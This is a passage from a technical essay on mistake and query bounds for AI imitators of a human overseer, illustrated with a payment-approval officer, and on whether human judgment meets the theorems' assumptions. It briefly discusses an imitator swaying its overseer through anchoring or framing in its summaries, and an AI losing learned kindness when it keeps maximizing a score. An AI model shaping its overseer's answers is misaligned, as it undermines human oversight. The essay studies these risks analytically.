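mistakes on average. Over 10,000 payments, M is 500 and the bound is 590. Over a million, it is 50,840, of which only 840 are regret. By the standards of ordinary online learning, this is a success. But the imitator still disagrees with the officer on 5 percent of payments, and the total keeps growing.

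A subconstant guarantee no longer holds here. In the earlier example of a million payments, 300 wrong proposals caused a total loss of at most 0.03, because Plaut and colleagues' distance check limits the loss from each one. With 50,000 wrong proposals, the bound on the loss is 5, which guarantees nothing. Reducing the radius from 10 cents to 0.4 cents lowers the bound to 0.2, but the imitator may then have to ask about 256,000 payments that the officer approves and another 256,000 that the officer refuses. Since the number of wrong proposals now grows in proportion to T, the radius must shrink like 1/T to keep the loss bound at 0.2, and the bound on queries then stays above half of all cases at every horizon.

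This officer would do less damage than the bound allows. When the imitator would otherwise approve a payment of 470 dollars, it finds no approval within 10 cents and asks the officer. It stays safe but keeps asking about nearly 5 percent of payments forever. The bucket algorithm, which uses no policy class, would do better here because the officer's rule has only four segments.

### Random slips

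The same 5 percent matters much less if it consists of random slips. Suppose the officer does have a limit in the class, and each answer is wrong independently with probability at most γ. We now count a mistake only when the imitator departs from the limit itself, which is what the officer meant to apply. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

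For 1,024 limits, this is about 12 when γ is 5 percent and 52 when γ is 25 percent, however many payments arrive. At 5 percent, the officer slips about 500 times in 10,000 payments, so the imitator becomes far more reliable than the officer.

The imitator does this by multiplying a policy's weight by 0.23 whenever the policy disagrees with the officer's answer. When a wrong limit and the true limit give different answers on a payment, the officer answers correctly with 95 percent probability, which multiplies the wrong limit's weight relative to the true one by 0.23. With 5 percent probability, the officer answers incorrectly, which multiplies the relative weight by 4.4. On average, the relative weight is multiplied by 0.44, and the formula's denominator is 1 minus this number.

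Cohen and colleagues' imitator aims to reproduce the overseer's behavior, including mistakes. If its policy class contains "a limit of 700 dollars with 5 percent slips", it learns to reproduce the slips too.

Infinite classes are harder to learn. If the officer approves only one supplier out of infinitely many, an imitator makes at most one mistake when the officer never slips, but with slips the number of mistakes grows at least like log T. Slips must also be independent. An officer who always makes the same error about the same kind of invoice is following a different rule, and the imitator will learn that rule if the class contains it.

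### A poor fit when actions decide the next case

These bounds take the sequence of cases as given. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies imitation without realizability when the imitator's own actions lead to the next case. The imitator learns in rounds, as in DAgger. Li and Zhang proved that if it must choose a single policy from the class for each round, even at random, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

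The proof in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* needs only two policies, such as "always approve" and "always refuse". Suppose each episode has 100 invoices and the officer would approve the first. If the imitator approves it, the supplier gets careless and sends 99 invoices that the officer would refuse. If the imitator refuses it, the supplier sends 99 flawless ones. An imitator that follows "always approve" is therefore wrong 99 times per episode, and one that follows "always refuse" is wrong 100 times. But the two policies always give opposite answers, so one of them is right on at least half of all the cases collected. The imitator's regret is therefore at least 49 decisions per episode, however long it learns.

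The imitator can fix this by mixing the policies at every decision. If it tosses a fair coin to choose a policy for each invoice, it gets about 50 of the 100 wrong, while the better fixed policy would have got 49.5 of them wrong. Tossing one coin per episode doesn't help, because the imitator then follows a single policy throughout. Li and Zhang show that mixing at every decision gives sublinear regret for every finite class.

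Even when regret is low, error remains if no policy in the class matches the overseer. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the overseer on 1 percent of cases, an episode has 100 decisions, and the overseer can recover from any error within five decisions. In Li and Zhang's bounds, the poor fit then causes a loss of up to 5 decisions per episode with interaction and up to 100 with behavior cloning. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this kind of error; removing it requires a class that fits the overseer better.

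Li and Zhang's efficient algorithms require a small set of cases in which any two policies in the class differ on at least one case. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) covers any policy class, provided the imitator can draw cases from a distribution that spans a wide enough range.

### Slips in recordings

Random slips also do more harm when they influence later cases. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) studies an overseer who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and slips otherwise. The imitator has to do as well as the overseer would without slips.

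If the overseer has a 5 percent chance of slipping at each decision (η = 0.05), only 0.6 percent of recorded episodes with 100 decisions contain no slip. After a slip, a recording may show only cases the overseer never meant to reach. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings an imitator needs can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the imitator knows exactly how and how often the overseer slips.

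Interaction avoids this because the imitator takes its own action, so a slip in the overseer's answer does not change the path. The imitator can also meet the same situation repeatedly and follow the most common answer. If the overseer's intended actions involve no chance, the number of episodes needed then doesn't depend on their length. The table assumes 1,024 policies, a 5 percent slip rate and a target loss of about a tenth of the maximum reward, and ignores constant factors.

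| Decisions per episode | Recorded episodes without a slip | Recordings needed in the worst case | Interactive episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 380 | 86 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 14,000 | 86 |
| 300 | 1 in 5 million | 390 million | 86 |

The overseer has to answer every case in an interactive episode, for a total of 8,600 answers when episodes have 100 decisions. If the overseer's intended actions are partly random, the bound for interaction grows with the square of the episode's length, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

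The interactive algorithm doesn't require the slip rate as an input, but it requires slips to be limited. If there are two possible actions and a slip always picks the wrong one, slips must occur less than half the time. Without some such condition, no imitator can tell what the overseer intended.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on small language models that added 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The model acting as overseer had a 20 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and wrote random symbols from then on. Behavior cloning and two standard interactive methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two variants suggested by the theory reached perfect accuracy. In these variants, unlike in the standard interactive methods, the learner writes its most probable output instead of sampling one, so it adds no randomness of its own to the path.

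### Learning which answers are acceptable

An overseer can look inconsistent because several answers are acceptable. Suppose the officer approves everything up to one limit, refuses everything above a higher one, and decides by mood in between. With whole-dollar limits up to $1,024, there are 524,800 such standards, but the officer's decisions between the limits could follow any pattern. Those decisions are hard to predict, and there is no point in requiring the imitator to predict them, since either answer is acceptable there.

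Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore assume only that the standard comes from a known class. The imitator has to give an acceptable answer, which need not be the overseer's. It starts with a weight of 1 for each standard and then handles each case as follows:

1. It gives the answer that is acceptable under the standards with the greatest total weight.
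2. It sees the overseer's answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was acceptable.
3. It strikes out every standard under which the overseer's answer is unacceptable.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining standard under which its own answer is unacceptable.

This imitator gives at most log₂ N unacceptable answers for N standards, or 19 in the example. The standards that accept the imitator's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept the overseer's, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never exceeds N. The true standard starts with a weight of 1, which doubles with each unacceptable answer, so it can double at most log₂ N times.

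Step 4 is essential. Suppose the officer refuses every invoice because refusal is the only acceptable answer. A standard that also allows approval fits this record perfectly, and an imitator that adopts it may approve every new invoice. Joshi and colleagues show that maximizing the likelihood of the recorded answers can fail in this way. Developers commonly use this method to train language models on examples.

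A softer version of the algorithm tolerates an overseer who sometimes gives unacceptable answers. If the overseer gives 500 unacceptable answers in 10,000 cases, the imitator gives at most about 780.

Seeing one acceptable answer per case can still reveal too little. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example in batch learning, which we can read as a choice between auditing, approving and refusing. Under all but one of the possible standards, auditing is always acceptable, as is either approval or refusal, depending on the invoice. Under the remaining standard, auditing is never acceptable but approval and refusal always are. An officer who never audits does not reveal which kind of standard applies. The imitator then cannot rely on auditing, and it cannot learn the other answers either, because they follow no pattern. Asking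 once whether an audit would be acceptable would settle the matter. (This is consistent with the log₂ N bound, because N doubles with every possible invoice.)

If the overseer's standard is outside the class, demonstrations can mislead the imitator even about a single repeated case. Suppose the officer demonstrates each of the three actions a third of the time. This could happen if two of the actions are both acceptable two thirds of the time and only the remaining action is acceptable otherwise. Someone who knew which two actions these were would choose one of them and be wrong in a third of cases. The imitator sees the same demonstrations whichever two they are. Averaged over the three possible pairs, it is wrong in four ninths of cases, no matter how many examples it has.

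### Rules that leave some answers open

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) also lets the overseer's rule allow several actions, but requires the imitator to list them. Leaving out the action the overseer takes is an *overconfidence* mistake, and listing an action the rule forbids is an *underconfidence* mistake.

Kosoy proves that, for a finite number of actions and ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes can only stay bounded, grow like √T or equal T, depending on the policy class.

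Suppose the officer may approve or refuse invoices from every supplier except one, whose invoices must be refused, and the imitator doesn't know which supplier that is. The adversary sends 100 invoices from one supplier, and the officer refuses them. If the imitator keeps listing both actions, this supplier can be the exception, which makes 100 underconfidence mistakes. If the imitator ever lists only refusal, the officer approves that invoice, which makes one mistake, and the adversary moves on to a new supplier. With 10,000 invoices, the adversary can repeat this for 100 suppliers, so it forces 100 mistakes either way. This is possible because the officer's actions never prove that an alternative is forbidden. An imitator that needs only one acceptable answer could refuse every invoice and never be wrong.

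The same three growth rates occur in *apple tasting*, where a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy shows that apple tasting is essentially a special case of ambiguous learning. All these results assume that the true rule is in the class. Kosoy leaves open the case where it is not, and reports that standard methods do not seem to work there.

### Overseers who drift or react

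In most theorems, the overseer follows one policy for the whole run. With full feedback, the imitator can also handle a few sudden changes. If the officer changes the limit up to five times in 10,000 payments, the imitator can treat each possible schedule of limits as a policy. There are about 10^36 schedules, so Halving makes at most 119 mistakes, compared with at most 10 when the limit never changes.

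*Tracking regret* generalizes this idea by comparing the imitator with a sequence of policies instead of a single one. The bounds grow as the sequence becomes more complex. In *Dynamical Models and Tracking Regret in Online Convex Programming* (2013), a sequence counts as simple if it follows a known pattern of change, so a limit that rises with a published price index would add little to the bound.

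If an overseer's rule keeps drifting, the imitator never stops making mistakes. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) describes the best general result for cases drawn from a fixed distribution. An imitator can keep its error rate at ε if the chance that two successive rules disagree about a case is at most of order ε²/d, where d is the VC dimension. This is because the imitator needs about d/ε recent answers to reach an error rate of ε, and the rule must not move by more than ε while the imitator collects them. If the rule is a payment limit and the error rate is 1 percent, the limit may move by about 10 cents per payment, ignoring constants, and the imitator still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million payments.

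Drift is worse for an imitator that asks only when it is unsure, because it stops asking once it has ruled out all but one limit. If the officer then lowers the limit from 700 to 600 dollars, the imitator keeps approving 650-dollar payments forever. If it also asks about a random 1 percent of payments, it takes about 1,000 payments on average to discover the change and wrongly approves about 100 of them. To notice changes that can come at any time, the imitator cannot let the share of payments it asks about fall to zero.

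The main reason to fix the overseer's answers in advance is Cover's argument, in which the overseer responds to each action by declaring the opposite action correct. Ben-David and colleagues therefore require the overseer to settle each answer before learning the imitator's random choice. Many of the proofs for smooth cases go further and fix the whole rule before the first case, so that the adversary cannot fit it to the results afterwards.

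Regret is also hard to interpret when the overseer reacts to the imitator's earlier actions. Suppose the officer has a monthly budget of 50,000 dollars and refuses everything once it is spent. An imitator that approves too many large payments early in the month will see later refusals that a stricter limit would have prevented. Regret measures the stricter limit against those refusals, so it does not show how well that limit would have done. Including the month's spending in each case's description makes the officer's rule fixed again, but the imitator's actions then affect its future cases, which is a harder problem that requires different methods.

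An officer who agrees with whatever the imitator proposes gives it no information. In Plaut and colleagues' protocol, the officer can answer before seeing any proposal, which prevents such automatic agreement, but the officer can still react to earlier decisions. Joshi and colleagues allow these reactions as long as every answer is acceptable under a fixed standard. Their bound covers an officer who becomes stricter within the gray zone after several large approvals, but not one who changes the zone's limits.

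## Whether human judgment meets the conditions

Littlestone dimension is a property of a policy class, and a class that contains only one officer's policy has dimension zero, however odd that policy is. The practical question is whether some class of low dimension contains a rule that matches what the officer does. The evidence on this is indirect, because the main studies of human judgment did not try to measure a Littlestone dimension. Psychologists have, however, studied a related question for decades: how well a simple formula predicts an expert's judgments.

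### Simple formulas for expert judgment

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated on an 11-step scale how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies each of 11 scores by a weight and adds them up. The average correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the formula was 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), even though clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a plain sum cannot express. Paul Meehl, who had collected the data, chose the task because of that belief.

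Suppose the psychologist and the formula each turn their ratings into yes-or-no decisions by calling the upper half of the patients psychotic. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.77 means that they disagree about 22 percent of the patients.

This result is typical. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 experimental settings and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, from 2008, counts 249 settings.) The average correlation between people's judgments and their formulas was 0.80, which corresponds to disagreement in about 20 percent of yes-or-no decisions. The correlation did not depend on how many pieces of information, or *cues*, people had to combine.

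A weighted sum with a cutoff is a scoring rule, and with 11 scores the class of such rules has VC dimension 12, which is enough for learning if the cases are smooth. The class has infinite Littlestone dimension unless there is a margin around the cutoff, and a margin seems unlikely here. If patients' weighted sums follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, about 8 percent of them lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the cutoff. Rounding helps more. If each score is a whole number from 0 to 99, there are at most about 10^235 different linear rules, so Halving would make at most 780 mistakes in imitating a psychologist who followed one of them exactly.

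But a good fit doesn't show that the expert follows a linear rule, because weighted sums can approximate many rules that they cannot reproduce. Goldberg recounts an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and color. The experimenters deliberately made the right answers depend on how the three cues combined, so the true pattern was not linear. By the end, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the right ones. A linear formula fitted to that person's answers had a higher correlation with the right ones, 0.89.

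Some of the reported fits are also too high, because a formula with several weights can fit a short record by chance. With five cues and 25 judgments, the formula would reach a correlation of about 0.46 even if the judgments were random. People made 25 judgments or fewer in a quarter of Karelaia and Hogarth's settings. For Goldberg's 861 patients and 11 scores, the correlation expected by chance is only about 0.11. Measurement error can also distort the averages, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for it properly.

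Experts may also use information that the formula lacks. In most of these studies, the experimenter gave everyone a fixed list of cues, but in some, people had to find and assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth found that in the second group, the part of people's judgments that the formula missed correlated more strongly with the true outcome (0.13 on average, compared with 0.03). They infer that people were relying on information the investigators had left out. An imitator can also lack information that the expert uses. If the officer recognizes a fraudster's voice on the phone and the imitator sees only the invoice, no rule based on invoices matches the officer's judgments, and realizability fails.

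### Slips and stable rules

The 22 percent disagreement could come from slips by the expert or from the expert following a rule that the formula cannot express. If the expert slips independently on 22 percent of answers, the bound for an online imitator with 1,024 policies is about 40 mistakes, however many cases arrive. If the best policy in the class is wrong about 22 percent of cases because the expert follows another rule, an imitator as accurate as that policy makes 2,200 mistakes in every 10,000 cases.

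Both explanations seem to be partly right. Goldberg says clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. He also reports that, for many clinical decisions, a linear formula predicts an expert about as well as the expert's own reliability allows. Suppose this means that two sets of ratings by the same psychologist would have a correlation of 0.77, the same as the formula's.

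If the two sets of judgments consist of the same stable part plus independent noise, the formula misses almost a quarter of the psychologist's stable judgment, which is the part an imitator could learn. The stable part would account for 77 percent of the variance, and a perfect model of it would have a correlation of √0.77, or 0.88, with either set. The formula accounts for 0.77², or 59 percent, of the variance. That leaves 18 percent for stable judgment that is not linear and 23 percent for noise.

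Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists should remove most of the noise. When Goldberg did this, the formula's correlation rose to 0.89, which leaves about 21 percent of the variance unexplained. Part of that unexplained variance may come from the study's design. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the whole scale within each group, so the same profile could get a different rating among sicker patients. Within the three largest groups, the correlation was between 0.89 and 0.94, leaving 12 to 21 percent unexplained.

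Noise of this kind also violates the bound's assumption that the rate of slips stays below some fixed number under one half in every case. A psychologist will rarely put an extreme profile on the wrong side of the cutoff, but may give a profile right at the cutoff either answer with equal probability. The bound on slips therefore doesn't cover an expert whose underlying score is noisy, unless few cases fall near the cutoff.

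A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because it leaves out the noise. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, Goldberg's formula agreed more closely with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist did, although the fitting did not use those diagnoses. Even formulas fitted to 86 patients were more accurate than the psychologists on the other 775 in 72 percent of comparisons. The average gain was small (a correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 instead of 0.28), but Karelaia and Hogarth found a larger one, from 0.55 to 0.64. An imitator that learns what the overseer meant to do can therefore be more accurate than one that also reproduces the overseer's slips. In Goldberg's data, averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists gave a still higher correlation of 0.35, but this requires every psychologist to judge every case.

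Some inconsistencies follow a pattern. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied whether people avoid making the same decision twice in a row. NBER's *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) summarizes the results:

| Decision-makers | Effect of the previous decision |
|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 3.3 points more likely to reject after an approval |
| Loan officers in India, paid for approvals regardless of quality | 8 points less likely to approve after an approval |
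| Baseball umpires, 1.5 million called pitches | 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after a called strike |

The effect was stronger after longer streaks and when successive cases were similar or close in time. It was weaker among experienced decision-makers and when people had stronger incentives to be accurate. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out the alternative explanation that a case looks worse because it follows a good one.

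Apart from the loan officers' 8 points, these effects change only a few decisions in a hundred, far fewer than the formulas get wrong. An imitator can also learn them if each case's description includes the officer's previous decision. If an officer has one limit after an approval and another after a refusal, there are 1,024² policies, and Halving's bound rises from 10 to 20. The effect of what the officer last saw may be harder to reproduce. An imitator that asks only about unusual invoices gives the officer a sequence of hard cases, and earlier records of ordinary work don't show how the officer responds to that.

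### Predictions by large models

Language models can predict a much wider range of behavior than linear formulas. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that the data consist of over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur outperformed every specialized model of those tasks.

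Pirolli argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether replicating human behavior indicates that a model shares the mechanisms of human thought. For an imitator, this matters only in unfamiliar cases, because two models can match people on every known task and still disagree with each other elsewhere, just as 500 different limits fitted the officer's record from last year.

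Centaur's success is evidence that human choices are regular, but it doesn't provide a useful mistake bound. The model is a version of Llama 3.1 70B. If all 70 billion weights were free to vary and took 16 bits each, the bound would be about 1.1 trillion mistakes, more than 100,000 times the number of choices in the data. The data also includes only about 170 choices per person, so the model can learn much more about people in general than about any one of them.

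An imitator has to match a particular overseer. The closest tests of this use *digital twins*, language models that are given information about a person, such as earlier survey answers, and then answer new questions as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on 17 tasks and found average accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. But on individual questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline. Correlations across a person's whole set of answers were much higher. This suggests that the twins could predict which answers were common but often not who would answer differently.

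The twins were also more rational than the people. Zhang and Ma checked 16 known effects, most of them errors of reasoning, that had appeared in the human sample. The twins reproduced 5 to 11 of them, depending on the model. In one question, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, but with five of the models only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins did. In another task, all the models chose the option most likely to succeed every time, while only 30 percent of the people did. Because such human errors are systematic, an imitator built this way would repeatedly depart from a biased overseer in the same direction. This might improve its decisions, but it would imitate the overseer poorly.

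*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar pull toward the average. In one of its studies, twins and people had similar average scores for quantitative and intuitive skills, but the twins' scores varied less from person to person. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, twins that received a person's full record did better than those that received only demographic facts. Correcting the twins with a sample of real answers removed most of the difference in average scores but barely improved the correlations on individual questions.

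An accuracy of 72 percent should be judged against how consistently people answer. Suppose someone who answers a yes-or-no question twice gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, and changes answers only because of slips. Each answer then differs from the person's usual one about 11 percent of the time, so an imitator that always gave the usual answer would match 89 percent of the answers. An imitator can therefore match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them.

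*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a twin that answered survey questions on a seven-point scale for a crowd worker if the model gave its answer a probability above 75 percent, and otherwise left the question to the worker. The twin answered 51.1 percent of the questions and left the rest. This saves substantial work, but the theorems require the share of questions left to the worker to go to zero, and under this rule it need not. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, the twin can give answers with almost a one in four chance of being wrong, which may be acceptable in a survey but would be reckless with large payments.

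### Similar cases and similar actions

Local generalization limits the harm of copying the overseer's action from a similar case. Plaut and colleagues defend this condition in *Safe Learning* by arguing that the ability to transfer knowledge between similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence, and they cite research in psychology and education.

Research on how people transfer knowledge supports the condition only where the overseer acts alike in similar cases. If the officer approves payments of both 600 and 601 dollars, copying one answer to the other case does no harm. The condition matters only at the boundary, where the officer approves one payment and refuses the next. Whether it holds there depends on how much damage the wrong action would do, which the research does not establish.

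If experts often give either answer near their cutoff and nobody notices any ill effects, the choice probably matters little there. That inference is plausible for a spot on an X-ray that measures 3.1 mm instead of 3 mm, provided the risk of cancer rises gradually with size. It is weaker when the harm is rare or appears years later, because experts could then be making serious errors near the cutoff without finding out.

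Legal cut-offs are a clear exception. Suppose a court accepts appeals for 30 days and rejects any filed later. A clerk who treats day 31 like day 30 may lose the whole case. If a case is described only by the number of days, local generalization holds only with an L of at least 1 per day, which is too large to guarantee anything. But the deadline is public, so the designer can add an "on time" feature that places appeals filed on days 30 and 31 far apart. For L to be 0.001 per unit of distance, they would have to be at least 1,000 units apart.

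Other cases look similar but have very different consequences. Two invoices may match except for one digit of the bank account number, and the second account may belong to a thief. Changing one character in a computer program can reverse what it does. A distance that counts differing features would treat such cases as neighbors. The designer would need a distance based on consequences, but defining one requires much of the knowledge that the imitator was supposed to get from the overseer.

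Even with a suitable distance, the imitator needs a reliable way to compute it. The crowdsourcing twin's confidence can't replace the distance check, which tests whether the overseer has approved that action in a nearby case. Confidence measures how strongly the model favors one answer, and it can be high even for an invoice unlike any the model was trained on.

### Ordinary traffic and deliberate search

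Whether cases are smooth depends on the base distribution. Suppose 2 percent of invoices are for exactly 500 dollars. If the base spreads payments evenly over the 102,400 possible amounts in cents, that is 2,048 times the expected share, so σ is at most 0.0005. If the base is last year's invoices, and the same share of them were for 500 dollars, the amount is no more common than expected. Plaut and colleagues allow any fixed base in *Safe Learning*, so ordinary cases can meet the condition even if they are very unevenly distributed.

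Changes in the traffic reduce σ. If one kind of invoice rises from 0.1 percent to 20 percent of the total, σ is at most 0.005. If a kind of invoice that never occurred in the base starts to arrive, σ is zero relative to that base.

Someone can look for the imitator's weak points and still meet the condition. Suppose a supplier draws 1,000 invoices at random from the base and submits the one most likely to fool the imitator. The submitted invoice can belong to a given set only if at least one of the 1,000 does, and the chance of that is at most 1,000 times the set's probability under the base. The supplier is therefore a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.001. In general, choosing the worst of k random draws gives σ = 1/k.

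An imitator that knows the base distribution can handle such a supplier. For 10,000 payments and a payment limit fixed in advance, its bound is about 50 mistakes when σ is 0.01 and about 58 when σ is 0.001. If it doesn't know the base distribution, the general bound, which is of order √(T/σ), is about 3,200 mistakes when σ is 0.001.

A supplier who learns from each reply is far more dangerous than one who guesses blindly. Forty steps of binary search can narrow the officer's limit to a billionth of a dollar, while random guessing would take about a trillion draws to come as close. The condition is therefore plausible for ordinary customers and for people who make a limited number of blind attempts, but implausible for attackers or automated systems that adjust each attempt based on the last.

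Some environments violate the condition even without an attacker. When a software agent runs a command, the command and the state of the files may determine the output exactly. The next case then has only one possible value, and σ can't exceed that value's probability under the base. This probability is usually tiny for long outputs.

### Influence of the imitator on the overseer

The proofs also assume that the overseer's rule does not change in response to the imitator, which research on human judgment gives reason to doubt. Two of the effects that Zhang and Ma looked for are *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen, and *framing*, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options appear as gains or losses. An imitator supplies an anchor when it proposes a credit limit before asking for the officer's figure, and it chooses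 the frame when it summarizes the case for the officer.

If the officer sees each payment in full and answers before seeing a proposal, neither effect has an obvious way to influence the answer. But this takes more of the officer's time, and in complicated cases the officer may need a summary, which then becomes part of the case. A fixed rule for responding to summaries could still belong to a policy class, but the imitator would partly determine the officer's answer through the summary. Even a perfect copy of that answer might not match what the officer would have done alone.

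The order of the cases can matter too. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of the previous decision was stronger when two similar cases came close together. An imitator that sends similar questions in one batch might therefore get different answers than if it spread them over a week.

### Overseers who keep learning

A finance officer who meets a new kind of fraud will study it and develop new ways to recognize it. Two AI safety researchers, Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, disagreed in an online exchange about whether imitation can reproduce this kind of learning. Wyeth's plan for safe AI assumed that a system trained only to imitate humans would probably not pose an existential danger. Byrnes answered that it would lack the human ability to keep learning, and so would be much less capable than the people it copied.

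Byrnes argued that adding a separate learning method would restore the ability, but the system would then no longer be a pure imitator. In his example, an AI learns to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximizing its score, it soon stops being kind. Wyeth replied that the plan did not involve a second objective, and that better algorithms could imitate people for longer, including the way they learn.

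Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero would train up to a rating of 2,500, the level of a human grandmaster, while a neural network learned to imitate every stage of its improvement. The network would then have to continue that improvement on its own, with fixed weights, up to 3,500. A player with that rating would be expected to score about 99.7 percent against one rated 2,500. Byrnes and Wyeth agreed that an ordinary network would fail. Unlike Byrnes, Wyeth expected a future imitation learner to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

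In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that language models can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning itself, at least not well enough to follow someone who spends years building a new field. An ideal learner that considered every possible program could imitate another learner, because the other learner's algorithm would be among the programs. A real network has a much narrower range of hypotheses. Once its training ends and its weights are fixed, it would have to reproduce in its temporary activity alone what another system achieves by changing its own weights millions of times.

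A commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself. Each new word passes through the whole network again, so later steps can build on ideas worked out in earlier ones. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, then given a linear algebra textbook. He predicted that it could not answer hard questions beyond the book, because with fixed weights its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. The commenter thought that larger models, or training that rewards useful notes, might overcome this. Nobody had run the experiment, so both were relying on intuition about what networks can do.

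The imitators in the theorems have an advantage over the frozen network because they keep updating as long as they keep querying the overseer. The argument about ideal learners also applies to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's result. If the list of policies contains a program that describes how the officer learns, the officer follows one fixed policy that takes the whole history as input. But the program would need access to what the officer learns from, such as a conversation with a colleague or a newspaper report. An imitator that receives only invoices and the officer's answers to its queries has to treat the resulting changes in the officer's judgment as drift, and can follow them only if it keeps querying.

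How well the conditions hold depends on the task:

| Condition | Evidence | Tasks where it is plausible | Tasks where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's rule is simple | Linear formulas have correlations of about 0.8 with people's judgments but miss about one yes-or-no decision in five | Routine judgments from a fixed list of facts | Judgments that use facts missing from the description |
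| The rule is stable | Experts are noisy, and previous decisions shift the next one by 1.5 to 8 points | Clear cases, experienced overseers with incentives to be accurate | Cases near a cutoff, tired or hurried overseers |
| Similar cases call for similarly safe actions | Mostly argument, with indirect support from experts' inconsistency near cutoffs | Risks that rise gradually with a measurement | Account numbers, program code, deadlines missing from the description |
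| Cases are smooth | Mostly argument | Ordinary traffic, a limited number of blind attempts | Step-by-step attacks, tools with exact outputs |
| The overseer is independent of the imitator | Indirect, from anchoring, framing and sequence effects | The overseer sees the full case and answers before any proposal | The imitator summarizes the case or proposes an answer first |
| The overseer does not keep learning | Thought experiments on both sides | Settled procedures over short periods | Research, new kinds of fraud, long deployments |

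## What the results mean for safety by deference

Many proposals for safe AI have the system do what a trusted person would do and ask that person when it is unsure. The argument for them has four premises:

1. The overseer acts safely in every case.
2. The imitator takes the overseer's action in all but a few cases.
3. In those few cases, it asks first or makes an error that does little harm.
4. Questions become rare.

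If the first three conditions hold, the system is nearly as safe as the overseer. But using the system has no advantage over having the overseer do the job alone unless the fourth holds too.

| Premise | What supports it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer is safe | No theorem | Human error, situations new to the overseer |
| Mismatches are few | Finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with smooth cases | An overseer outside the class, or a real-valued limit and an unrestricted adversary |
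| The imitator asks first or errs cheaply | Local generalization with a distance check, or a Bayesian imitator that keeps the true policy in its top set | One exception in a narrow band where every mistake is fatal (Theorem E.3) |
| Questions become rare | Plaut and colleagues' Theorem 6, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's Theorem 1 | Overseers whose rules have more independent parts than the imitator has questions (Theorem 4.1) |

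The guarantees only compare the imitator with the overseer. An overseer with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each case has a 37 percent chance of getting through a million cases without one, and a perfect copy does no better. The overseer may also have to take over in a situation the overseer did not create. For example, an officer who has never overdrawn an account may not know how to rescue one that the imitator has overdrawn.

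If the overseer is not learnable, the imitator's design determines what fails first. An imitator with a distance check usually fails first by asking too many questions. The officer who also refuses payments between 450 and 500 dollars would get about 50,000 questions in a million payments. Answering them at two minutes each would take roughly a year of work, but the company can see the problem and no harm has occurred. An imitator with a fixed limit on questions starts guessing once it reaches the limit. The worst case is an imitator that asks only when its candidate policies disagree, because they may all choose the same wrong action. A question rate that does not fall is therefore a useful warning, but a low rate does not show that the imitator has learned the overseer's rule.

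### What the impossibility results rule out

Theorem 4.1 shows that for every imitator whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases, there is some overseer it cannot safely imitate. But some imitator could safely imitate any given overseer, since an imitator that happened to start with that overseer's answer for every section would never make a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a particular system will fail with a particular overseer.

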